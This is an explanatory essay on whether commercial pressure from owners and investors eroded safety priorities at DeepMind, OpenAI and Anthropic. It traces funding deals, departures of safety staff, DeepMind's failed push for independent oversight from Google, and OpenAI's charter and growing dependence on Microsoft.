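# Commercial pressure and safety priorities in frontier AI labs, from DeepMind to OpenAI and Anthropic

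## What is the pattern, and what would show that it is real?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. DeepMind (founded in 2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021) are three of the best known. Their founders believed that advanced AI could do grave harm and that they would handle it more carefully than others. Each company then took very large sums from a corporate owner or investors. At each, some of the people most concerned with safety later left, lost authority or moved into larger teams. Critics see a common pattern in which commercial pressure wore down the founders' caution, but the companies give other explanations.

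In *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history based on more than 80 interviews, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) find it paradoxical that the people who say they worry most about AI are often the keenest to build it. Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's three founders, told them he saw no contradiction, saying the aim was to reduce the dangers of a useful technology, not to stop it.

Which labs count as "frontier" depends on the measure. The research group Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if, when it was released, it was among the ten models trained with the most computation. Judging by the computing power available to each company, Epoch AI placed five labs at the frontier in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Anthropic almost certainly had much less computing power than OpenAI.

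Much of this work aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The companies define AGI differently, as *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out. OpenAI's definition refers to economically valuable work and Google DeepMind's to cognitive tasks, while leaked documents show OpenAI and Microsoft tying AGI to $100 billion in profits. The definition matters because some of the promises in this history take effect only when someone decides that AGI has arrived or is close.

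### Why a lab needs so much money

DeepMind could start with £1.4 million from the investor Peter Thiel and his firm. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows that the record cost of a training run rose from under $1 million a decade ago to hundreds of millions of dollars by July 2026. Epoch AI found that costs across 45 frontier models grew 2.4 times a year. At that rate, a cost of $1 million becomes about $80 million in five years. At all three companies where Epoch AI compared the figures, most of the computing budget for research went on things other than the final training run, such as experiments.

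Including the cost of serving customers makes the totals very large. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A charity with the same expenses would have to raise nearly $10 billion every three months.

Donors can also change their minds. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and counted on money from Elon Musk. An extract from Gary Rivlin's *AI Valley*, published in Big Think, describes how that money came into doubt as Musk complained that OpenAI had fallen hopelessly behind Google.

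Anthropic's sales did not cover its costs at first. In December 2025 its optimistic projection for the year was an operating loss of $5.2 billion (before items such as interest and depreciation) on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to figures that Epoch AI took from The Information. On 26 October 2026 the company announced that it had filed to sell shares to the public (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the filing that Anthropic had raised about $141 billion, still held $131 billion of it, and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. It had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. With that much to pay, Anthropic needs its customers at least as much as it once needed investors. To raise still more capital, it proposed in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell 801 million new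 shares at $70 to $78 each, which comes to between $56 billion and $62.5 billion before fees.

Safety research does not in itself require a frontier lab's budget, since people can study smaller models or models that someone else built. The founders needed capital because they had decided to compete at the frontier. According to Metz and colleagues, they justified that decision by the belief that they alone could keep AI from endangering the world. Anyone who doubts that belief will also doubt that the money was necessary.

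### What safety work is, and what it competes with

Safety work is research, testing and policy meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that escape human control. Some staff try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour before release (red-teaming). Others study what happens inside a model (interpretability), investigate incidents and near-misses, or write the rules on which safeguards a more capable model requires.

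Much of this runs on the same chips that labs use to train the next model and serve paying customers, and those chips are scarce. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion and reported that even this would not buy enough computing power to meet demand. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that labs pool computing power for safety tests, partly so that scarcity does not lead them to give the tests lower priority.

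Staff are scarce too. Fletcher and Khan argue that interpretability has little commercial visibility, and so little protection when product teams want the same engineers' time. The incentive is fairly clear, but this is an inference from it, not a measurement of any lab's budget.

Time is another difficulty, because a full test needs a nearly finished model, which the company could soon be selling. OpenAI's leaders saw this early. In their charter, which Felstead quotes, they expressed concern about AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

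Commercial pressure is the influence of owners, investors, customers and rivals on what a lab builds, when it releases it and what it spends on safety. This pressure can also favor safety. Felstead grants that a lab may have a profit motive to build safe AI if the market demands it or the lab fears costly regulation. A bank that pays for a chatbot wants one that will not leak its clients' data, so a lab will spend money to prevent leaks. But research on whether a much stronger future system would obey its makers has no immediate buyer. If commercial pressure weakens safety work, the damage should appear first in such long-range research and in the time left for testing before a launch.

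### Three claims

The alleged pattern is really three claims:

1. A lab whose founders put safety first takes capital that it cannot do without.
2. The owner, the investors or the market then gain weight in its decisions.
3. Safety-minded staff leave, are absorbed into other teams or found a new lab, where the cycle restarts.

The claim about capital is the easiest to support but proves the least. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), drawing on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, describes the sale to Google as giving DeepMind a parent company with plenty of cash, which OpenAI and Anthropic still lack. The claim would be weakened by a lab that stayed at the frontier on donations alone, or by evidence that founders had turned down enough money on less demanding terms. But any company that failed to raise the money would have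 fallen behind and would no longer count as a frontier lab. It is therefore unsurprising that all the frontier labs took capital, and the fact that they did doesn't show how the capital affected them.

The weight that commercial pressure carries in decisions is harder to observe, and legal control is only a partial guide to it. On paper, Anthropic's investors have little control, because a trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of directors and the founders' own company has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Customers and rivals have no votes at any lab, yet they can still affect when it launches a product. A record of costly decisions made against commercial pressure would count against the claim. For example, a lab might have delayed a profitable release or given up a large contract, over the objections of the people whose money it depends on, and held to that decision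 afterwards. Refusals that lost a lab little money would be only weak evidence. Internal documents showing that people with nothing to gain had wanted the same release on the same day would also count against the claim.

The claim about staff needs the most careful wording because it must distinguish departures from absorption. A departure is a person leaving a lab for any reason. Absorption is a safety group losing its separate authority when a parent company or larger team takes it in. This can happen without resignations, so counting resignations won't detect it. The relevant evidence is who could delay a launch before the change and who could afterwards.

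It also matters who counts as safety-minded. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Yet Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model its basic abilities, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026). David Robinson, who left OpenAI within weeks of him, had led transparency work on the safety team, according to *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (Bloomberg, 2026). Both cared about safety, but only Robinson worked on it as his job, and a tally that mixes the two kinds of people can be made to support almost any conclusion.

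Fletcher and Khan come closest to a systematic test. They mapped the moves of about 60 people among some 40 organisations and concluded that safety-oriented staff tend to leave for Anthropic or new ventures, while commercially minded staff stay at OpenAI or return to it. But the map covers prominent leaders, so it doesn't measure how often less famous engineers move. Some cases also don't fit the pattern well. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, left Anthropic within six months of joining. Lilian Weng, formerly OpenAI's vice-president for research and safety, returned to the company in 2026 to lead work on AI that improves itself, as Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders are due to share control of it after the sale of shares. The claim would be wrong if safety staff left no more often than colleagues of similar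 rank, or if the labs they founded did not repeat the cycle.

### Main deals and departures, 2010–2026

Accounts differ on some details. The New York Times history gives Google's offer for DeepMind as $650 million, while the software company Tag1 says it was over $500 million and dates the purchase to January 2014. Fletcher and Khan date Ilya Sutskever's exit from OpenAI to June 2024, but Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) gives May. The source for the date of DeepMind's merger with Google Brain, Google's other AI research group, is Silicon Forward's *The Great Frontier AI Reset*. The source for the 2026 change of leadership is the company's own announcement, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026).

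| Date | Lab | Deal or departure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | DeepMind | Thiel and his firm invest £1.4 million | Metz and colleagues |
| Jan 2014 | DeepMind | Google buys the company | Tag1 |
| Late 2015 | OpenAI | Musk, Sam Altman and others found it | Metz and colleagues |
| Feb 2018 | OpenAI | Musk leaves | Metz and colleagues |
| 2019 | OpenAI | Adds a capped-profit company; Microsoft invests its first $1 billion | Fletcher and Khan |
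| Dec 2020–Feb 2021 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Dario and Daniela Amodei and colleagues leave OpenAI and found Anthropic | Fletcher and Khan |
| By early 2022 | OpenAI | Microsoft adds $2 billion | Metz and colleagues |
| Apr 2023 | DeepMind | Google merges it with Google Brain | Silicon Forward |
| 2023 | Anthropic | Amazon commits up to $4 billion, Google $2 billion | Metz and colleagues |
| Nov 2023 | OpenAI | Board removes Altman; he returns after five days | Fletcher and Khan |
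| May 2024 | OpenAI | Sutskever leaves | Axios |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Jan Leike, co-head of the Superalignment safety team, leaves and later joins Anthropic | Fletcher and Khan |
| Aug 2024 | OpenAI | Schulman leaves for Anthropic | Fletcher and Khan |
| Sept–Nov 2024 | OpenAI | Mira Murati, then Weng, leave | Fletcher and Khan |
| Nov 2024 | Anthropic | Amazon commits a further $4 billion | Fletcher and Khan |
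| Aug 2026 | DeepMind | Hassabis gives up daily control; his successor reports to Google's chief executive | Pichai and Hassabis |
| Sept 2026 | Anthropic | Coxon resigns | Stanciuc |
| Oct 2026 | OpenAI | Robinson's resignation becomes public | Bloomberg |
| Oct 2026 | Anthropic | Files to sell shares to the public | Anthropic |

### Rival explanations

Each departure in this list may have resulted from the deal above it, but at least five other explanations could fit much the same list.

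- Personal conflict. "There is disagreement, mistrust, egos," Altman told Metz and colleagues. If this is the main cause, the trouble should follow particular people around and should turn up in labs with no investors to please.
- Ambition. The founder of a new lab gets control and a large stake, and investors have been generous. H, a Paris company that former DeepMind staff launched, raised $220 million in its first round in 2024, according to Business Insider. Sutskever's new company raised more than $1 billion. On this account people should leave when money is easy to raise, whatever they think about safety.
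- Better offers. Felstead cites a pay package of over $200 million with which Meta hired one engineer from Apple. Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, as Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports, and nothing in that account links either move to safety.
- Disagreement about research. Yann LeCun clashed with Meta's leadership over research direction before he left, according to Axios. This one is hard to separate from commercial pressure, since a quarrel over which research gets the chips is usually also a quarrel over what will sell.
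- Ordinary turnover. People leave fast-growing companies all the time, and only a comparison with other staff and other firms can show whether safety teams lose more.

Several of these can be true of one person at once.

### A departure, a stated reason and a cause

Suppose a researcher named Ana runs a testing team at a lab. In March the lab moves half her team's chips to a product launch. In May she resigns and writes that the company no longer takes safety seriously. In June she starts at a rival for twice the pay.

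Anyone can check that Ana left. Her stated reason is firsthand evidence of why, but she may have chosen it to make herself look good or to avoid criticizing a manager she disliked. The case that the launch caused her to leave would be stronger if, for example, she had threatened by email to resign over the chips before the rival called, or if similar teams that kept their chips had not lost their staff. If she would have taken the rival's offer anyway, her departure would be poor evidence that the lab cut its testing for the sake of the launch, though it may still have done so.

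Internal emails are rarely available in real cases. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson said he quit because OpenAI's sprint from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, and the company replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson was well placed to know because he had written the safety reports for 12 launches, but both statements could be true.

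Employees and employers sometimes give different reasons for the same departure. When Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to start a company, Google's chief executive told staff that Dean wanted to try something new. Dean told the New York Times, in an interview that Nolan cites, that a team outside a public company has room to make decisions that are not purely in its financial interest. Only Dean's reason points to commercial pressure, and neither reason concerns safety.

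## Why did DeepMind's founders fail to win independent oversight from Google?

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in January 2014, then spent seven years trying to regain some control over it. They wanted people outside Google to have a say over any AGI that DeepMind built. They failed mainly because Google owned DeepMind, paid its losses and increasingly saw AI as the core of its own business. The founders had little leverage other than threatening to resign.

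The fullest account is Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), which was excerpted in the magazine Colossus. Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so the book is strong evidence of what Hassabis wanted but weaker evidence of how the executives he was bargaining with saw things.

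Two earlier pieces of journalism can be used to check this account. Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google*, in the Economist's magazine 1843, drew on 25 sources, most of them anonymous, after Hassabis had refused several interview requests. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks with Google were over, and Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* reproduces the main passages of that report.

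### Why sell at all?

Hassabis wanted a single team to build AGI. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong essay on Mallaby's biography, he imagined elite scientists working in seclusion, rather like the Manhattan Project, and thought this gave the best chance of a safe result. The reasoning is that teams racing each other will be tempted to skimp on precautions, while a team that is far ahead has time to slow down. But the plan could work only if everyone else with talent and money accepted Hassabis's leadership. His co-founder Mustafa Suleyman was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board.

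DeepMind needed a lot of money to stay far ahead. It raised £2 million at the start, most of it from Peter Thiel, but by late 2012 Thiel had decided against investing more because he thought the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. Hassabis also disliked spending time on fundraising, and in Mallaby's account these constraints pushed him towards a sale.

Hodson disagrees. He writes that Hassabis didn't need to sell, since DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to fund research by designing games. Both accounts could be right, because DeepMind may have had enough money to pay its staff for some time but no way to buy the computing power that Hassabis thought AGI would take. According to *Book review*, he chose Google mainly because it credibly promised that computing power. He turned down a bid from Elon Musk and a higher offer from Facebook, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg,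 didn't seem to him to grasp that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

So a shortage of money is a fair explanation only in the sense that DeepMind had too little for what Hassabis wanted to do. OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent company could, with difficulty, raise enough to compete, but Hassabis did not have their example in 2014. He also gained personally from the sale, with stock that Hodson estimates was probably worth around £100 million.

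Google has never disclosed the price it paid for DeepMind. Lincoln Daily News carried a report at the time repeating a $400 million figure from the technology site Re/code, and Google declined to comment on that figure. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* put the price at about $500 million and Hodson put it at $600 million, both below the New York Times figure.

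### What Google agreed to in 2014

The founders got Google to promise that it would set up an ethics board and would not use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes. Popular Science reported that the board was a condition of the sale, but admitted it had no idea what the board would mean in practice.

Five years later, a person familiar with the deal told Hodson that senior London barristers had drawn up a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which both companies signed in the year before the sale. It gave the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might come into existence, and stopped Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. The source considered this solid legal backing.

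The contract was a remarkable one for a buyer to sign, but it had weaknesses. It concerned AGI, which didn't exist, so it had little bearing on the products DeepMind went on to build for hospitals and Google's data centres. The two companies could also easily disagree about when a system counted as AGI, since a great deal of money would depend on the answer. And the contract would be awkward to enforce, because under English company law a sole shareholder can remove a company's directors, who would normally take a dispute with the shareholder to court.

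The board was also not independent in the ordinary sense. Another of Hodson's sources said that all three founders sat on it. It could protect DeepMind from Google, but was much less suited to protecting the public from DeepMind's mistakes. The public could not check whether it did either, because DeepMind would not name the members or describe their discussions. The Guardian asked repeatedly and got one answer on the record, in January 2016, when Hassabis said that the board was internal, had convened and was "progressing very well".

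### The safety board at SpaceX

Five months before that answer, in August 2015, DeepMind held a safety board meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, attended and heard DeepMind's plans. By the end of the year, both were backing a new rival, OpenAI. *Book review* quotes a passage in which Mallaby writes that Hassabis had invited them in good faith and that they used what they had heard "to double-cross him".

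The board failed because its members had interests of their own. In 2015, few people outside the big companies knew enough about AGI to question DeepMind's plans and cared enough to attend. Many of those who did were also the most likely to build AGI themselves or pay someone else to. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind the year before and was still bitter about losing to Google. A disinterested board would have kept DeepMind's secrets better, but it might have understood less of what it heard.

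This version of events comes from Hassabis's side. Musk had often said that he feared a big corporation controlling AI, and he had quarrelled with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who thought it "speciesist" to worry about machines replacing humanity. If Musk believed that Page would end up controlling AGI, he had a reason to start a competitor regardless of what he heard at SpaceX. Either way, Hassabis had hoped that the leading people in the field would work as a single team under some common oversight, and now some of them were competing with him.

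It isn't clear whether the board Hassabis described to the Guardian was the one that met at SpaceX. If it was, "progressing very well" was too favorable a description.

### Project Mario

In the same month as the SpaceX meeting, Google announced that it would become one of several companies under a new parent, Alphabet. This gave DeepMind's founders an opportunity to seek a separation like the one Google's self-driving car project later got when it became Waymo, its own company within the group. Mallaby's excerpt describes their campaign, called Project Mario.

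DeepMind's founders proposed a board with nine members: three from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent. If the board decided by simple majority, DeepMind and Alphabet would each need at least two of the independent members to win a vote, so the outsiders would settle any dispute between them over a dangerous system. This went well beyond the 2014 arrangement. A lot would still have depended on who could appoint and dismiss the independent members, and the SpaceX meeting had shown how hard it was to find suitable people.

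In 2016 the talks produced a term sheet, which outlines a deal before the binding contract is written. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected that AI was central to Google's products.

His argument made commercial sense. Waymo could expect to find its own customers, but DeepMind's only customer was Google. DeepMind's British filings show more than $7.8 billion in revenue over the five years to 2024, all from other parts of Alphabet. If Google had let DeepMind go, it would have paid to develop technology its own products needed and then had to ask a board of outsiders for permission to use it. Few chief executives would agree to that, and shareholders might well object if one did.

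But Pichai's objection did not address the founders' argument that AGI would be too powerful for any one company to control. *Book review* says that Mallaby documents considerable tension between Pichai and Hassabis around 2017, and that Pichai sounds rather short-sighted about how far AI could go. If that is right, Pichai thought AI was too valuable to give up but did not believe it would become dangerous enough to need outside control.

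The founders then planned to raise $5 billion outside Google, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion of it. Hoffman had attended the SpaceX meeting, so either the quarrel was over or Hassabis wanted the money enough to overlook it.

DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, according to Hodson, and $5 billion would have covered losses of that size for more than a decade. But its costs rose, and the British filings have since shown that it spent more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital on its operations. Money alone could not have freed the company, because Google owned the shares and had no duty to sell them. Outside money could still have made a mass resignation more believable, since the staff would have had somewhere to go.

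Besides money, the founders wanted a new kind of organisation called a "global interest company". According to the Journal passages on Slashdot, one of their ideas was to use a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought a single corporate entity shouldn't control such powerful AI. DeepMind's leaders were confident enough to tell staff at a 2017 retreat in Scotland that they planned to break away from Google.

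DeepMind's founders came closest to winning independent oversight in 2018, with an agreement that included $15 billion over ten years. That averaged $1.5 billion a year, about four times DeepMind's 2017 loss. The agreement collapsed before it took effect.

Its chances of revival fell further in December 2019, when Page stepped down as chief executive of Alphabet and Pichai replaced him. Hodson had described Page as Hassabis's sympathiser at the highest level. Pichai, who had objected to the term sheet, now ran both Alphabet and Google. In the same month Suleyman announced that he was leaving DeepMind for a policy role at Google.

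In late April 2021, after Google called off talks on giving DeepMind more autonomy, Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over. He added that an ethics board would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Most of the board's members would be senior Google executives, who would therefore be reviewing their own company's use of AI. Under the 2014 arrangement, by Hodson's account, the three founders had sat on the board themselves.

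The Journal's reporting supports the outline of Mallaby's story, in which the founders negotiated for years over a nonprofit-style structure and Google refused. The large sums of money in the story come from Mallaby's account. Hodson complicates the story by noting that by early 2019 Google had not interfered much with DeepMind. The founders were therefore bargaining mainly over a future danger. They couldn't point to a series of reckless decisions that an independent board would have prevented, and Google had little reason to accept a remedy for a problem it had not yet caused.

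### What each side could threaten

Google owned DeepMind and its intellectual property, subject to any enforceable limits in the 2014 contract. It also supplied DeepMind's computing power and covered its losses. In 2017, DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54 million but spent £200 million on staff alone. Researchers privately wondered whether Ruth Porat, Alphabet's frugal chief financial officer, would curb DeepMind as she had curbed Google Fiber, an internet service that Alphabet put on hold once it was clear that profits were decades away.

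Many of DeepMind's staff felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google. Hodson writes that this loyalty gave him considerable power over Google. If he left, hundreds of researchers might follow, and Google preferred having them in London to losing them to Facebook or Apple. Good publicity also strengthened his position. An audience of 280 million watched AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go in 2016, and the scientific prestige was useful to Google, which faced complaints about privacy and fake news.

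If the founders had resigned in 2017 and taken half the researchers with them, they would have had to leave behind the code, the trained models and access to Google's data centres. They would have needed about £100 million a year for salaries, before buying any chips. Google would have lost a great deal of talent but kept the technology and Google Brain, its other AI research group, while the founders would have had to start again.

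The founders also had a personal financial reason to stay, because part of their payment from the sale was an earn-out that they would receive only if they remained for an agreed period. A source close to DeepMind told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed the earn-out dates back by two years. Google could also wait, because even talks that led nowhere gave the founders a reason to stay and to keep their best people with them, as long as they still hoped for independence. This is a guess about the effect of the delay, not evidence that Google negotiated in bad faith.

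### Two outside panels that closed

DeepMind and Google both tried outside oversight on a smaller scale during the talks. DeepMind set up a health division under Suleyman in February 2016. Its program Streams, which would warn doctors when a patient was deteriorating, needed hospital records. Suleyman therefore recruited an Independent Review Panel of well-known people from British health care and technology. He also wrote that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google accounts, products or services.

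One panel member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than real oversight. Several people told Hodson that Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and that Suleyman had scoffed at the idea. A DeepMind spokesperson did not recall this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, argued that it offered "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected, because its members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly.

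In November 2018 Google announced that it would take over DeepMind Health, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. The panel closed. DeepMind said it had designed the panel for a British business and the same structure was unlikely to suit a global one. It also said that combining the health teams would bring more resources, that contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent, and that Google could not use the patient data for its other products.

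These are reasonable arguments for redesigning the panel but poor ones for abolishing it, since patients had more reason to want independent scrutiny once Google was taking over the service. The panel could criticise the company publicly, but it could not prevent the takeover that led to its closure.

Google's own experiment with outside advice was much shorter, lasting little more than a week. In March 2019 it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, with eight outside members, to consider ethical questions about AI. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google then dissolved the council, saying that it couldn't work as intended in the current environment and that the company would find other ways of getting outside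 opinions.

Commercial pressure explains little of the council's failure, which began when staff revolted over the choice of members. The panel and the council were each created by a company that gave them no power to stop a project and could close them at will. A nine-member board with binding votes would have been a different kind of body, which may be one reason Google found it so much harder to accept.

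### From separate lab to product division

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had to defend its search business. About five months later, Hassabis told Mallaby that it was "wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group, Google DeepMind.

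The merger ended what remained of the plan to separate, but it gave Hassabis far more power inside Google. In October 2024 he also gained the team behind the Gemini app, Google's chatbot. TipRanks' *Google moves Gemini app team to DeepMind unit in reorganization* quotes a memo in which Pichai said the change would improve feedback between teams and allow "fast deployment" of new models. Hassabis now ran the research, the models and the main consumer product built on them. He could presumably delay a launch himself, which no member of an ethics board had been able to do, but he would have to answer to Pichai if it was late.

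That arrangement ended on 5 August 2026, when Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) called it the biggest change of AI executives since OpenAI's board temporarily removed Sam Altman in 2023. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been chief technology officer, took over the Gemini models, the app and frontier research. He reports to Pichai as a senior vice-president, so Google DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive.

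Accounts of the reasons differ. Pichai and Hassabis presented the move as a chance for Hassabis to focus fully on AGI and science, and Pichai wrote that the two had long discussed such a role. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking who said that nobody had forced him out. Hassabis had been handing duties to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year because he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive.

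In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said they thought power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California and the lab was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step" in a gradual trend. Google denied this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research.

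When Hassabis stepped aside, Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, and Google's models trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic, especially at coding. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* quotes a memo in which Kavukcuoglu told staff that they must work "with absolute intention and velocity". An executive told Albergotti that people at Google expected the change to speed up AI development. So even if Hassabis left the job willingly, Google used the vacancy to bring the lab closer to its product schedule.

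### Does a seat at the table work better?

Mallaby reports that Hassabis has come to believe that personal influence matters more than formal structure. On this view, someone who worries about AI should want to take part in the company's decisions.

There are good reasons for this view. People who write a charter have to guess which situations will matter years later. An ethics board that meets occasionally sees what managers choose to show it, whereas the head of a lab can hear about a worrying test result the day it comes in. By the end of 2024, Hassabis had more say over Google's AI than any oversight body had ever had. But the view also suits Hassabis, who lost the argument over structure and then gained that influence himself.

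Google's 2014 promise to DeepMind's founders covered military and surveillance use, and in 2018 the company also publicly pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that language in February 2025, when Hassabis was at the height of his influence, and signed a contract with the Pentagon the next year. Hassabis publicly supported the change and co-wrote the company's post about it, which argued that democracies should lead in developing AI. He may have been right to change his mind, but the founders had asked for a binding promise in 2014 so that Google's policy wouldn't depend on what anyone there, themselves included, thought ten years later.

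The best evidence for Hassabis's view would be a launch he held back on safety grounds against Pichai's wishes. The delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro don't qualify, because the engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed them on the company's failure to prioritize coding.

Hassabis's change of role also complicates the argument. If Pichai eased him out, then Pichai could always have taken his influence away. If Albergotti's sources are right that Hassabis had tired of running a product business, his influence lasted only as long as he wanted the job. Either way, someone else now decides when Gemini is ready, and Hassabis can no longer delay a model on his own authority. He may keep some influence, since he will advise Kavukcuoglu on models and work with Pichai on AGI strategy, and people might even listen to him more now that he has no product deadlines.

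Formal structures have no better record at Google. The 2014 contract led to no publicly known decision, and the two outside panels closed. The contract and the panels all left Google in control of the money and the company. The founders had asked for a stronger arrangement in which independent members would hold the deciding votes and funding would be fixed ten years ahead, but Google never let them try it.

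## How did OpenAI, founded to counter Google, come to depend on Microsoft?

OpenAI began with a board that answered to no shareholders, something DeepMind's founders never got from Google. OpenAI's founders set out to compete with Google, found that donations would not cover the cost, and turned to Microsoft for money and computers. Microsoft acquired rights to use and sell OpenAI's technology without buying the company, and those rights grew over several deals.

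Much of the detail comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of the founders, brought against OpenAI, Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Microsoft. A federal court in Oakland, California, tried the case in April and May 2026. The witnesses spoke under oath, but several had a lot at stake. Brockman's stake in OpenAI is worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and Musk had launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

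### Why a nonprofit?

OpenAI's founders announced it on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. In the press release, reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), they said they would work for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and wanted to spread AI as widely as they safely could.

Musk's main worry was Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. He told the court that Google then had all the money, computers and talent for AI, and that "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The founders also feared what they called an "AGI dictatorship", in which one person controlled the technology and became uniquely powerful. That phrase appears in a 2026 New Yorker profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*.

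Being a nonprofit also helped OpenAI hire. According to the New Yorker, Altman assured his first recruits that OpenAI would stay purely nonprofit, and programmers accepted much lower pay to join. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's reputation for doing the right thing greatly reduced its cost of capital. If so, the promise was worth money to OpenAI, and the early staff had already given up wages for it when the structure changed.

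It is less clear how firmly the founders had ruled out profit. Musk testified that he had not opposed a for-profit arm, but said "the tail shouldn't wag the dog". He expected the arm to have limited profits and to close once somebody had worked out how to build AGI.

### The quarrel over control

In August 2017 an OpenAI program beat an elite human player at an international video game competition. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, testified that the win showed OpenAI could compete with DeepMind. The win also convinced the founders that further progress would "need a big computer" comparable to the human brain. They began discussing "lots of outlandish ideas" for getting one, including for-profit structures, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026).

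By Sutskever's account, Musk did not object to making a profit but insisted on control of the new company and a majority of the economic interests. The others refused. Altman told the court that they had started OpenAI partly because they didn't think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". That fits what the founders had said in 2015, but Altman also had a personal interest in refusing, because he and Musk were competing to be chief executive.

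Musk also proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, his electric car company. Sutskever opposed a merger, Courthouse News reported from the trial. A merger would have made OpenAI, much like DeepMind, a research lab inside a public company with other products to sell, with Musk in charge instead of Google's executives.

Musk left the board in February 2018. He had already stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million in 2017, though he kept paying the office rent until 2020, according to the legal analysis *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense*. He says he stopped funding OpenAI because its leaders were deceiving him, while Altman says Musk abandoned them. OpenAI had lost its biggest backer. Musk puts his contributions at roughly $38 million, or about 60% of its early funding, according to Briefly's *Judge clears path for Elon Musk's OpenAI lawsuit*.

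### The charter and its merge-and-assist clause

Two months after Musk left, OpenAI published a charter in which it said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and that it expected to need substantial resources. It also made an unusual promise, now known as the merge-and-assist clause, to a future competitor.

The clause commits OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI before we do". OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

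The promise was meant to prevent a race at the most dangerous moment. If two labs are each a year from AGI, both have a reason to cut their safety tests short, because the slower one may lose everything. If the lab that is behind has promised to help the leader, the leader can take more time.

But OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival shared its values, was careful enough, and had a better than 50% chance of success. A lab's leaders will rarely find it easy to conclude that a competitor is both ahead of them and trustworthy. And no rival could sue to enforce the promise, since the charter was not a contract with any of them.

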